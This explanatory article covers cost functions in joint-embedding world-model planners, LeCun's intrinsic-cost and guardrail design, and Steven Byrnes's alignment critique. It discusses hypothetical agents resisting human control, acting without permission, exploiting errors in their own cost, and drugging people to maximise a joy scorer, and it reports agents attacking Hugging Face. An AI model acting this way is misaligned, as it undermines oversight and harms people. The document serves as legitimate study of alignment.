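# Cost modules and goal-image energies in joint-embedding predictive world models

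## How an agent plans by minimising a cost over predicted states

Some AI agents plan by running candidate action sequences through a model of their surroundings, scoring each predicted outcome, and carrying out the sequence with the lowest score. Control engineers have used predictive models this way since the 1950s, mostly with equations of motion they wrote themselves. In newer systems, the model is a neural network that learns from recorded video and robot data how one moment leads to the next.

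In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed building whole agents around a joint-embedding predictive world model, with a cost made up of a hard-wired part and a trained part. Most of the robot planners that followed use a simpler cost, the distance between a predicted outcome and an image of the goal. Both designs keep the agent's objective separate from its knowledge of the world, so someone responsible for the agent's behaviour could in principle inspect the objective by itself. How far that is possible in practice depends on how the parts work.

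### Encoder, predictor and cost

Take a robot arm with a gripper, a camera above a table, and a cup on the table. The gripper must reach the cup.

The camera image first passes through an encoder, a network that turns an image or video into an embedding. The embedding, also called the latent state, is the array of numbers that represents the observation inside the model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model of this kind, tested on simulated tasks, whose encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the current embedding and an action, such as a short movement to the left, and estimates the next frame's embedding. Together the two networks form a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Maes and colleagues train theirs only on recordings of frames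 and actions, without scores or task descriptions. The recorded behaviour need not be good, as long as it covers enough of what can happen.

The remaining part is the cost, a single number for a state or a plan, where lower is better. LeCun also calls it energy, and the two words mean the same thing. For the cup, an operator supplies a photograph of the gripper at the cup. The encoder turns this photograph into a goal embedding $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance

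$$C = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predictor's output for the end of the plan, $H$ steps ahead. A cost of this form is a goal-image energy. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control version of a Meta video model, rates candidate actions on real arms in much the same way, as Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) explains.

### Why the model predicts embeddings and not pixels

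LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict embeddings instead of the next camera image. He considers image prediction a dead end for video because nobody can predict details such as the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind or ripples on a pond for long without enormous resources, and most of that detail is irrelevant anyway. Since a JEPA never has to reconstruct the scene, its encoder can drop whatever it cannot make predictable. LeCun describes a trade-off between completeness and predictability, which the architectures of the encoder and predictor settle implicitly. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) claims that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state, which is probably too strong. If steam is hard to predict, the embedding of the cup may omit it, and no cost computed on embeddings can then distinguish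 a hot cup from a cold one.

The same freedom creates a problem in training. The training loss is the squared error between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the frame that actually followed. An encoder can bring this error to zero by outputting the same array for every image, but then every plan would have a cost of zero for every goal. Researchers call this representational collapse. One remedy is to use an encoder already trained on a large image collection and leave it unchanged. Maes and colleagues instead add a penalty that projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve, which constant embeddings do not. Their model did worse than two rival JEPA planners in Two-Room, the simplest of their four test environments, where an agent moves between two rooms. They suspect that the penalty is responsible because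 so simple a world has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. If they are right, the distances that the cost measures depend partly on the penalty as well as on the task.

### One planning cycle

The world model predicts outcomes from actions, but the agent needs to find actions that lead to a desired outcome. *Demo-JEPA* (2026) describes inverting the predictor directly as intractable, so planners search for actions instead. They usually use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the full algorithm. For the gripper, one cycle runs as follows.

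1. The encoder computes the embedding of the current camera image and the embedding of the goal photograph.
2. The planner draws a batch of action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean (the current best guess) and a spread.
3. For each sequence, the predictor computes the embedding after the first action, then takes its own output as the starting point for the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence. The arm has not moved yet.
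4. The cost function gives each sequence its squared distance to the goal embedding.
5. The planner keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites, and refits the distribution, so that its mean and spread are now those of the elites. It then returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds it outputs the final mean as the plan.
6. The arm carries out the first action of the plan, or the first few. The camera takes a new image and the cycle starts again.

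The last step makes the procedure model-predictive control (MPC), in which the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step or steps, observes, and plans again. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or uses up its allowed steps. Replanning is necessary because the predictor works from its own output in step 3, so its errors accumulate the further ahead it predicts.

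*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives a typical set of figures: 300 candidate sequences per round, 30 rounds, 30 elites and a horizon of five actions. Each plan therefore requires 9,000 predicted futures. The environment repeats each action for five steps, so the planner predicts 25 steps ahead. Maes and colleagues report that a complete planning run with their model takes less than a second.

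### A worked case

Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of 192. The current image encodes to (1, 1) and the goal photograph to (4, 3), so the squared distance before any movement is (1 − 4)² + (1 − 3)² = 13. Suppose also that an action is a pair of numbers, and that the predictor has learned to add the action to the embedding. The planner samples three candidate actions, each lasting one step.

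| Candidate | Action | Predicted embedding | Squared distance to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | (3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)² = 2 |
| B | (4, 2) | (5, 3) | (5 − 4)² + (3 − 3)² = 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1 − 4)² + (2 − 3)² = 10 |

An agent that had to choose now would take B. With CEM and two elites, the planner discards C and averages A and B, which gives a new mean of (3, 2.5). The predicted embedding for that action is (4, 3.5), at a squared distance of 0.25, which is better than any of the samples. The mean can also be worse than the samples. If one elite passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, their average runs into it, and the algorithm outputs the final mean without scoring it. Further rounds usually narrow the distribution to one side.

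Now suppose that the cup's handle blocks action B, and that the recordings never showed a gripper hitting a handle. The predictor still outputs (5, 3), and B still costs 1. In reality the gripper stops early, and the next camera image encodes to (2, 1), whose squared distance to the goal is 4 + 4 = 8. Action A, with a cost of 2, would have been the better choice. The cost of B was calculated correctly, but for a state that never occurred. Replanning from the new image limits the damage, but the planner can make the same mistake in the next round.

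### Reward from outside and cost from inside

In most reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward after each action. LeCun points out that the agent doesn't know the reward function and can probe it only by acting and observing the result, and that learning this way takes a very large number of trials. Maes and colleagues count the world-model systems Dreamer and TD-MPC among those that need reward signals or privileged access to the true state. A planner with its own cost function can, before acting, compute the cost of any state it can predict. An inspector can also compute the cost for any image and any goal without putting a robot at risk. This is the best technical reason to expect such an agent to be easier to examine. The drawback is that the cost describes a prediction, whereas a reward follows something that happened.

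### The specification problem

LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour. A designer can program it directly, define an objective that produces it when minimised, train the agent to copy an expert, or have the agent infer an objective from the expert's behaviour. He considers an objective much simpler to engineer than a complete behaviour, and more robust because the agent can adapt when conditions change.

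Adaptation is useful only if the objective is right. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective so that optimising it produces what its designers want. It arises even in the simple case of the photograph of the gripper at the cup. The operator cares about the gripper and the cup, but the photograph also fixes the position of a spoon, the shadows and the light from the window, without marking them as unimportant. It does not specify how hard the gripper may press or what route it should take. The cost in *LeWorldModel* depends only on the last predicted state, so a plan that scrapes the gripper across the table gets the same cost as a careful one if both end in the same predicted state. LeCun's planning loop adds up the cost over all predicted steps, so a designer who anticipates scraping can penalise it.

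With a goal image, people do not have to write a formula for "at the cup". Part of the work of specifying the goal moves to choosing the photograph, and part to training the encoder, which determines how much each difference between two images counts toward the cost.

### Four questions about auditability

An agent's objective is auditable if someone other than the agent can inspect and test it. For a planner of this kind, auditability depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

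A person can only partly read what the agent minimises. The formula for a goal-image energy fits on one line and anybody can look at the goal photograph, but the formula compares two arrays of unlabelled numbers. After training their world model, Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn its embeddings back into pictures. On a simulated task with an arm and a cube, the pictures of predicted states showed the general layout of the scene but lost finer details such as the angle of the gripper, which matters for grasping an object.

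In a simulator, where the true positions are available, a tester can check whether states with a lower cost really are closer to the goal. Showing that the embedding contains the positions is not enough. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position, Maes and colleagues could recover the block's location from the embedding almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999. But the cost adds up squared differences over all 192 numbers in the embedding with equal weight, whether or not they relate to the block. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* argues, mainly from experiments in Two-Room, that latent world models encode information their planners cannot use.

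A cost that ranks ordinary recorded states correctly may still misrank the states that a planner seeks out, because a search through 9,000 candidates favours plans whose cost is mistakenly low, as with the cup's handle. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that even models that faithfully predict the results of many successive actions do not necessarily succeed at planning.

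An agent's behaviour depends on its search method as well as its cost, so the cost alone is not enough to predict what it will do. Terver and colleagues ran several search methods on the same kind of embedding distance. Plain gradient descent, which adjusts the actions step by step to lower the cost, got stuck on two-dimensional navigation tasks where CEM did well, while Adam, another gradient method, outperformed CEM on a set of simulated arm tasks. CEM's performance depended heavily on the initial mean and spread and the number of elites. LeCun's design also allows a purely reactive mode, in which a trained policy network maps the current embedding directly to an action without using the predictor or the cost.

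## The 2022 design: a fixed intrinsic cost and a trained critic

The planning loop is one part of the agent that LeCun proposed in a position paper (version 0.9.2, 27 June 2022). He writes that other authors had already formulated almost all of the paper's ideas and that he proposes a way to assemble them into a whole.

The agent has six modules. Perception and the world model play the same roles as the encoder and predictor in the cup example. An actor searches for action sequences, a short-term memory stores states together with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module gives every observed or predicted state a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort", and the agent acts to keep this number low on average. LeCun's agent would have a cost to minimise as soon as it starts running, even without a task, whereas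 a planner with a goal-image energy first needs a goal image.

### The cost as a sum of drives

For each state $s$, the module adds two numbers:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part, which no training changes. $TC$ is the critic, a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Both are weighted sums of smaller parts:

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

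Each submodule $IC_i$ or $TC_j$ gives the agent one behavioural drive. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic terms for pain, hunger and instinctive fear. These would measure things such as excessive force on a joint, dangerous heat or chemicals, high power consumption, or a low battery. A legged robot could have a term that falls when it stands up, which would push it to learn to walk. A curiosity term would lower the cost of new situations, partly so that the robot explores and gives its world model more varied training data. LeCun also lists social drives. The agent would seek human company, and its cost would be lower when people praise it or those nearby are joyful, and higher when those nearby are in pain.

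Some of these terms are much easier to write than others. A term for overload can be a simple threshold on a force sensor's output. No sensor measures a bystander's joy, so a term for joy would need a recogniser trained on examples and then frozen, because the module is supposed to contain nothing trainable. Auditing that term would mean auditing a neural network. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leaves the hardest part of the objective unsolved.

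Even the simple terms of the intrinsic cost depend on trained parts, because its input is the state that the perception module estimates or the world model predicts. To penalise an excessive force before it occurs, the planner needs a trained predictor to predict that force. If the encoder keeps learning after deployment, the same hard-wired function can also return a different value for the same scene, because the scene's embedding has changed.

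### Why the intrinsic cost stays fixed

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, subject to neither learning nor outside modification, to prevent "behavioral collapse" or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

If training could alter the intrinsic cost, the easiest way to reduce discomfort would be to make the cost zero for every state, a failure similar to representational collapse in an encoder. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. Less extreme changes could weaken only the terms that interfere with a task.

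Immutability also helps an inspector, because a test of a hard-wired term remains valid as long as the agent runs and its encoder does not change. But mistakes in the term are also permanent, since the ban on outside modification, taken literally, would stop the designers from correcting them.

LeCun's case for an objective over explicit rules relies on the same division between a small fixed part and a large learned one. Suppose a hot pan sometimes stands on the table beside the cup. A rule that sends the gripper around the left side fails when somebody moves the pan to the left. A cost term for heat works for any position of the pan, as long as the predictor can anticipate the heat. But the term specifies behaviour only indirectly, so someone who reads it knows what the agent is penalized for and must still run the planner to find out which way the gripper goes.

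### How the critic learns

Looking further ahead takes more computation because the predictor has to run once for each additional step. The critic is meant to avoid much of this computation by estimating the discomfort that usually follows a given state. LeCun describes its training as follows.

1. While the agent plans, the intrinsic cost module stores triplets in the short-term memory. Each triplet $(\tau, s_\tau, IC(s_\tau))$ contains a time, the state at that time and the intrinsic energy of that state. The state may be one that the agent observed or one that the world model imagined.
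2. In a training episode, the critic retrieves an earlier state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic energy from a later time, $IC(s_{\tau+\delta})$.
3. It computes its own estimate $TC(s_\tau)$ from the earlier state alone.
4. Training adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the loss $\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\|^2$.

Suppose the gripper hovers beside the hot pan at time 10, when its intrinsic energy is 0. By time 12 the heat has reached the sensor and the energy is 5. With $\delta = 2$, the target for the state at time 10 is 5. If the critic's current estimate is 1, the loss is (5 − 1)² = 16, and training raises the estimate. Afterwards, a plan that ends beside the pan receives a high cost even though the intrinsic energy of that state is still 0, so the planner can avoid harm beyond its horizon.

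LeCun mentions more elaborate targets, such as a discounted sum of future energies, and compares the method with the critics in reinforcement learning algorithms such as A2C. But in his design, the critic estimates the output of another module in the same agent rather than a reward from the environment.

This procedure has two weaknesses that matter for an audit. First, the stored energy is the weighted sum $IC(s)$, so it depends on the weights the configurator chose at the time. A critic trained on a period when the heat term had a low weight will underestimate heat later. Second, when the memory holds imagined states, the predictor's errors enter the critic's training data.

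LeCun also wants the configurator to use the critic to direct the agent towards subgoals, but the training procedure doesn't explain how to train the critic for this. In his example, a transformer (a neural network that relates many inputs to one another) is trained to measure how far the state is from one in which a nut is set on a screw. A loose nut causes the agent no pain, now or later, so training the critic to predict future intrinsic energy cannot teach it this cost. Such terms could come from LeCun's option of inferring an objective from an expert's behaviour. This would produce a critic submodule that nobody wrote and that might have no connection with the intrinsic cost, so fixing the intrinsic cost would do little to constrain it.

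### The configurator's weights

The configurator receives input from all the other modules and can change their parameters and how signals pass between them. LeCun includes it so that the agent can reuse the same hardware for many tasks and carry what it learns about the world from one task to the next. He suggests that its most important function may be to set subgoals and adjust the cost module for each one.

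He also warns that if the configurator could alter the intrinsic cost in complex ways, the basic drives, including the terms that implement safety guardrails, might become difficult to control. He suggests letting the configurator change only the weights of the intrinsic terms, and allowing more flexible changes in the critic.

A small calculation shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the gripper can reach for the cup directly, past the hot pan, or take a detour. The cost has intrinsic terms for heat and power consumption, and a critic term for the remaining distance to the cup. The table gives each route's values and total cost under three choices of weights, listed in the order heat, power, distance.

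| Route | Heat | Power | Distance | Cost at 3, 1, 1 | Cost at 0.5, 1, 1 | Cost at 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Detour | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

At weights of 3, 1 and 1, the planner takes the detour. When the configurator reduces the weight on heat to 0.5, the direct route has the lower total cost. The direct route also has the lower cost at 3, 1 and 4, where the configurator has left the weight on heat unchanged and only made the subgoal more urgent. In a weighted sum, any term can be outweighed by another that is large enough, so locking the intrinsic weights does not by itself protect a safety term. To protect it, the planner would have to reject every plan above a certain heat before comparing the costs of the rest, or the designers would have to cap the critic's contribution.

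LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to make such choices and how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals that the agent can accomplish one by one. He calls the configurator the most mysterious of the least understood parts of his proposal. For an auditor, this is the most serious gap in the design, because the weights determine which objective the agent pursues at any moment and the design does not specify what determines the weights.

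### Subgoals that the planner infers

LeCun's agent would plan at several levels of abstraction, using a stack of JEPAs that he calls a hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA). The upper levels predict further ahead and in less detail. In his two-level version from 2022, the task cost applies to a predicted state at the upper level, and the planner searches for a sequence of abstract actions that minimises this cost. These abstract actions are conditions for the lower level's predicted states, and additional cost modules measure how far those states are from satisfying them. The lower level then searches for real actions that minimise these subgoal costs.

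In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his Harvard lecture slides, LeCun illustrates the idea with a journey from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level minimises the distance to Paris and produces a subgoal for the level below, which minimises the distance to the airport. A further step is to go down to the street and find a taxi.

The subgoals in the example have names, but those in the design would be targets in an unlabelled embedding, because LeCun wants the agent to learn its own intermediate steps instead of receiving them from a programmer. The planner would produce each target during the task and discard it afterwards. An inspector could log these targets and look for states that satisfy them, but could not check them before the agent runs. In the 2022 account of hierarchical planning, the lower level minimises the subgoal costs, and LeCun does not explain how the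 intrinsic costs enter that search. Without them, a subgoal of reaching the airport quickly could favour a dangerous drive.

### The policy copied from past plans

The third way around the intrinsic cost, after the weights and the subgoals, is to act without planning. LeCun distinguishes two modes of action, by analogy with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, the reactive mode, a policy network chooses the action, while in Mode-2 the agent plans with the world model and the cost.

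Mode-2 is slow, and because LeCun gives the agent a single world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. He therefore proposes training a policy network $A$ to reproduce planned actions. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and obtains a low-cost sequence of actions $(\check a[0], \ldots, \check a[T])$. The network is then trained to reduce the divergence $D(\check a[t], A(s[t]))$ between each planned action and its own output for the same state. Once the network is good enough, a single pass through it replaces the search. The agent can have many such policies and run several at once.

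A policy that copies good plans is as cautious as those plans in familiar states, but nothing ensures that it will be in unfamiliar ones, because neither the predictor nor the cost takes part in the decision. The cost module still computes and stores the energy of the state, so the memory would contain a record of the harm, but only after the action. If the designers replaced the agent's intrinsic cost with one that included a new term against spilling hot liquids, the planner would use the term at once, but policies copied earlier would keep pouring as before until somebody retrained them.

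LeCun also describes a use of the policy that avoids this problem. Its output can be the starting point for a Mode-2 search, which saves time while candidates are still chosen by their cost. An agent that used its policy only this way would be easier to audit but slower to act.

### From drives to guardrails

In his later talks, LeCun described the same architecture as "objective-driven AI" and put more weight on safety. The main change, already present in his July 2023 slides from MIT, splits the objective into a task objective, which measures the divergence from a goal, and a guardrail objective, which consists of immutable terms that ensure safety (LeCun, 2023). The goal-image energy is a task objective. A guardrail cost is meant to keep the agent out of forbidden states whatever its task, so it is a safety-related successor to the intrinsic cost. The simpler diagram omits drives such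 as curiosity and the wish for company.

In the 2024 slides, guardrails apply at every level of hierarchical planning and to the entire predicted trajectory. This addresses one difficulty in the original paper, since it would cover the dangerous drive to the airport. Because the world is not fully predictable, LeCun also allows the model to produce several plausible futures for the same plan, so the planner can choose the plan whose worst case is best. This helps with dangers that appear in at least one predicted future, but it would not help with the cup's handle, because the recordings never showed a gripper hitting it.

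LeCun's conclusion in the slides that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction" is too strong. A guardrail checks predicted states, so its protection depends on accurate predictions, and LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the state space among the problems still to solve. He also lists learning cost modules and intrinsic objectives for curiosity, two parts of the cost that he had already sketched in 2022. The planner in the slides minimises task and guardrail objectives together, without a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

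LeCun proposes addressing the alignment problem, how to make an AI system pursue what people intend, through trial and error and testing in sandboxes (isolated environments from which a system should not be able to affect anything outside). He compares designing objectives to making laws. The comparison fits poorly with immutable guardrails, since legislators amend laws when people find loopholes. Designers would have to finish the trial and error before making the guardrails permanent, and they would need some way of knowing that they had found the important mistakes by then.

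### What LeCun and AMI Labs claimed in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), where he is executive chairman. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". In optimisation, "subject to" introduces a constraint, which a solution must meet however good its score is. If the company means the phrase in that sense, its design is better than the weighted sum of 2022, because a large task term could no longer outweigh a guardrail. AMI Labs does not explain in that statement how the guardrails would work.

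LeCun has contrasted this approach with large language models, whose developers rely heavily on fine-tuning, or further training after the main run, to make them behave. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that systems should be controllable and safe by design, not by fine-tuning. He repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he said that specific prompts can bypass current language models' safety limits, and that objective-driven systems could evaluate safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this is not technically simple but thought engineering could solve it. The article adds that reliable prediction and planning in complex real environments have yet to be verified.

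The contrast with language models is fair but limited. A separate guardrail function has a definite input and output, so it is easier to locate and test than a limit that exists only as a tendency in a trained network. A prompt also cannot rewrite a hard-wired function, but if the agent takes instructions in words, a prompt could still influence the choice of task and, through the configurator, the weights on the cost terms.

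In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the year's incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable", including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the sandboxes around them were leaky and badly designed. The agents had no guardrail costs of the kind he proposes, so the incidents are not evidence for or against his design. His diagnosis is still relevant to it, because an agent that does exactly what people ask and still breaks into another company's systems is an example of the specification problem. A guardrail would have prevented the attack only if someone had thought to write down the limit in a form the agent could evaluate. LeCun's method for finding such omissions is testing in sandboxes, which depends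 on the kind of barrier he says the laboratories built badly.

### How much of the design exists

No published system appears to combine a hard-wired intrinsic cost, a critic trained to predict its future values and a configurator that sets the weights of both, although a small prototype could easily escape notice. In 2022 LeCun expected that overcoming the obstacles would probably take many years. AMI Labs has not published such a system so far, and it had no definite timeline for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

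Researchers have built parts of the design separately, and the hierarchy is the most developed. In 2024 LeCun listed an H-JEPA for toy planning problems among his group's projects, and on 5 October 2026 Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver, Michael Rabbat, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a preprint on a hierarchy of JEPAs that take actions into account. As *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes it, the top level plans towards the goal, and its predicted states become the subgoals of the level below. Other groups have trained costs for latent planners, or tested safety limits on such planners, without building the rest of the architecture.

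The planners in Maes et al. and Terver et al. have no critic and no cost term for force or heat. The operator who supplies the goal image does one part of the configurator's job, choosing the goal.

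## Arguments over whether a fixed cost settles what the agent pursues

LeCun fixes the intrinsic cost so that learning cannot change the agent's basic drives. This settles what the agent pursues only if the cost function is right from the start and keeps its meaning while the rest of the agent learns. Steven Byrnes accepts much of the architecture, but in his 2023 post he objects that the contents of the intrinsic cost module are missing and argues that nobody yet knows how to write the right function.

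### Drives that work against control

Byrnes notes that LeCun's paper gives no code or pseudocode for the intrinsic cost and covers the terms that should make the agent kind in a few sentence fragments. He acknowledges that a position paper is brief about everything. But he argues that the terms that are easy to write, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, give the agent reasons to resist human control, and that nobody knows how to write the terms meant to balance them.

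The reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, has resources and prevents others from changing the goal. Byrnes applies this to each drive. An agent that avoids a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might not recharge it. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over people who might hurt it, and a curious agent has a reason to escape people who give it nothing new to do.

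This can happen even if the cost function has no term for power or independence. Suppose a flat battery costs 10 and the world model predicts a 20% chance that nobody will recharge the robot. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2, so if plugging itself in without permission costs 0.5 in effort, the planner chooses that. If designers add a cost of 2 for acting without permission, the total rises to 2.5 and the planner chooses to wait. But once the estimated chance of neglect exceeds 25%, the planner chooses plugging in again.

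A robot that plugs itself in is harmless, and Byrnes's argument becomes serious only for an agent that can predict and influence people over long periods. A planner that looks five actions ahead using a model of a tabletop cannot represent the possibility that someone will refuse to recharge it. Byrnes is criticising the agent that LeCun wants to build, which would match or exceed human abilities.

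Designers could remove the three drives, but Byrnes answers that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that a useful task such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Designers could also treat the agent well, so that it has nothing to fear. Byrnes replies that good treatment makes people cooperative because they have other motives, including kindness and respect for norms, and that a sociopath may return kindness only while doing so benefits them.

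### A frozen scorer of human joy

The agent needs cost terms for kindness, which LeCun sketches as social drives. Byrnes guesses how an engineer would build these terms but says LeCun may have had something else in mind.

1. The robot records video while it does whatever it does at first, perhaps flailing at random.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, is in their company, is receiving praise, is near people who feel joy, and is near someone in pain.
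3. Engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain, and train a network to predict this average for any frame.
4. They freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost module.

Byrnes then describes an agent that straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin until they are delirious and thank it for keeping the drip running. The scorer could give this scene the best possible score, with 10 for interaction, company, praise and joy and 0 for pain, even though nobody wants this outcome.

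He doesn't claim that the agent would necessarily do this. People know that heroin feels good and mostly don't seek it out, and an agent may likewise never pursue a high-scoring state that is available to it. But he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't, and he calls this one of a near-infinite number of cases in which the scorer would give undesired results.

Some commenters objected to the example. One pointed out that on moral views that count only pleasure or satisfied preferences, the drugged people might be better off than before. Byrnes answered that supporters of those views would also regret switching on such an agent, since nothing guarantees that it would produce this outcome rather than some other odd one. Another suggestion was to score a future by how people today, informed and free from manipulation, would judge it, which would exclude the drugged case. Its proposer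 admitted that even if an AI understood this criterion, it could still be hard to make the AI pursue it. In LeCun's design, somebody would have to turn this criterion into a function that computes a number from a predicted state.

### How the search looks for errors

Byrnes traces the difficulty to generalisation, which is how a trained network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. His scorer learns from the labelled frames and must then rate everything the agent perceives. The critic learns from past intrinsic costs and must then rate plans that may be unlike anything in the agent's past. Alignment researchers call it an outer alignment problem when the scorer's cost does not track what the designers intended, and an inner alignment problem when the critic's estimate of a plan does not match the intrinsic cost that would follow.

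Ordinary generalisation errors turn up by chance, but an agent that searches for low cost also searches for errors that lower the cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger the scorer. It makes its own films, finds that certain textures make them extraordinarily pleasing, and plays them in a loop. These films are adversarial examples, meaning inputs that fool a network, and the network they fool is inside the agent. The critic has the same weakness, because if it mistakenly gives one strange plan a very low cost, a planner that compares a wide range of plans will tend to select that plan.

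If one plan in 10,000 has a mistakenly low cost, an inspector who checks 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of seeing one, while a planner that evaluates 9,000 independently drawn candidates has about a 59% chance. Candidates in CEM are not independent after the first round, because a faulty plan that reaches the elites shifts later sampling towards itself. The planner can therefore find and use errors that an inspector would probably miss.

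Byrnes sees promise in the idea that a penalty on unfamiliar plans might help, but the obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn new things or do research, which LeCun wants it to do. Byrnes also mentions that researchers could get around both problems if they could read the trained critic well enough to check its preferences directly against their intentions. The intrinsic cost would then not have to be perfect.

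In the comments, Byrnes separated two claims. The first is that the intrinsic cost sketched in the paper would almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill people. His argument supports this only weakly, because it depends on his own reconstruction of the scorer and on a very capable agent. The second claim, that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason for confidence, is much easier to defend. He agreed that small changes could make LeCun's version less bad, and rated his own proposals as no better than possibly safe.

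### Reading embeddings instead of pixels

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost takes estimated or predicted states as input, not the camera image, as Byrnes had assumed. The objection is correct, and it weakens the film example. A good world model would represent happy people on a screen differently from happy people in the room, so the intrinsic cost could assign the two different values.

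Byrnes conceded that the scorer's problem might shrink, but he saw no reason for it to vanish, and he thought the critic's problem would remain. He also thought labelling would become harder. People can rate a video frame by looking at it, but an embedding also carries information about how the model represents the scene. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label would depend on which of the two the embedding mainly reflects. A commenter proposed training more networks to translate the states into text, but labellers would then depend on the translation, which could omit the distress.

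Byrnes ended his answer with a question. If self-supervised learning keeps changing the latent variables, how can the cost that reads them be immutable?

### When the encoder keeps learning

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers. The first rises with the heat near the gripper, and the second rises with the brightness of the light. The designers hard-wire a cost equal to the first number. After more training, the encoder outputs the same information but with the two numbers swapped, so the unchanged cost now rises with brightness instead of heat.

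| Scene | Embedding before | Cost before | Embedding after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper at the hot pan, dim light | (5, 1) | 5 | (1, 5) | 1 |
| Gripper at a cool spot, bright light | (1, 5) | 1 | (5, 1) | 5 |

The planner used to keep the gripper away from heat and now keeps it away from light. The cost function is still immutable, but it now measures something different. Training would not reveal the change. If the predictor learns along with the encoder, a prediction of (4, 1) for a true (5, 1) becomes a prediction of (1, 4) for a true (1, 5), and the squared error is 1 in both cases. The penalty that Maes and colleagues use against collapse would not reveal it either, because it tests random directions and treats them all alike. The critic would make the problem worse, because it learns to predict the intrinsic cost and would learn the wrong one.

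Suddenly replacing the encoder is an extreme case, and an encoder that learns slowly is more likely to drift. Complete retraining is different because the training objective doesn't specify which number should represent heat, so two runs from different random starting points will generally arrange the same information differently.

Exchanging the axes leaves distances unchanged, so a goal-image energy stays the same if the planner encodes the goal photograph again. The squared distance between the two scenes in the table is 32 before and after. A goal embedding stored from the old encoder would no longer represent the same goal. A change of scale would alter the energy even if the planner encoded the photograph again. If the new encoder tripled the brightness number, differences in light would count nine times as much.

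The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder along with the cost, so that the predictor can keep learning without changing what the encoder's outputs mean. LeCun's design needs the predictor to keep learning, since in his Harvard slides he recommends adjusting the world model or the critic whenever a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. He does not specify there whether the encoder would learn too. The drawback of freezing it is that an agent whose encoder ignores steam could never learn to perceive it.

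Another commenter argued that immutability is a matter of degree, and that a fixed module is just one that learns very slowly, between versions of the system and with careful governance. He thought the rest of the agent could learn slowly too, so that critics, safety checks and people's understanding keep up, and concluded that the upper levels of the world model should hardly change within five years. This would keep the cost meaningful but give up much of the adaptation that makes a learned world model attractive. In the discussion of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023), he reported that after several weeks on LeCun's framework he had found nothing particularly convincing, and that LeCun had not "solved" alignment.

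### What is gained by defining utility on a model

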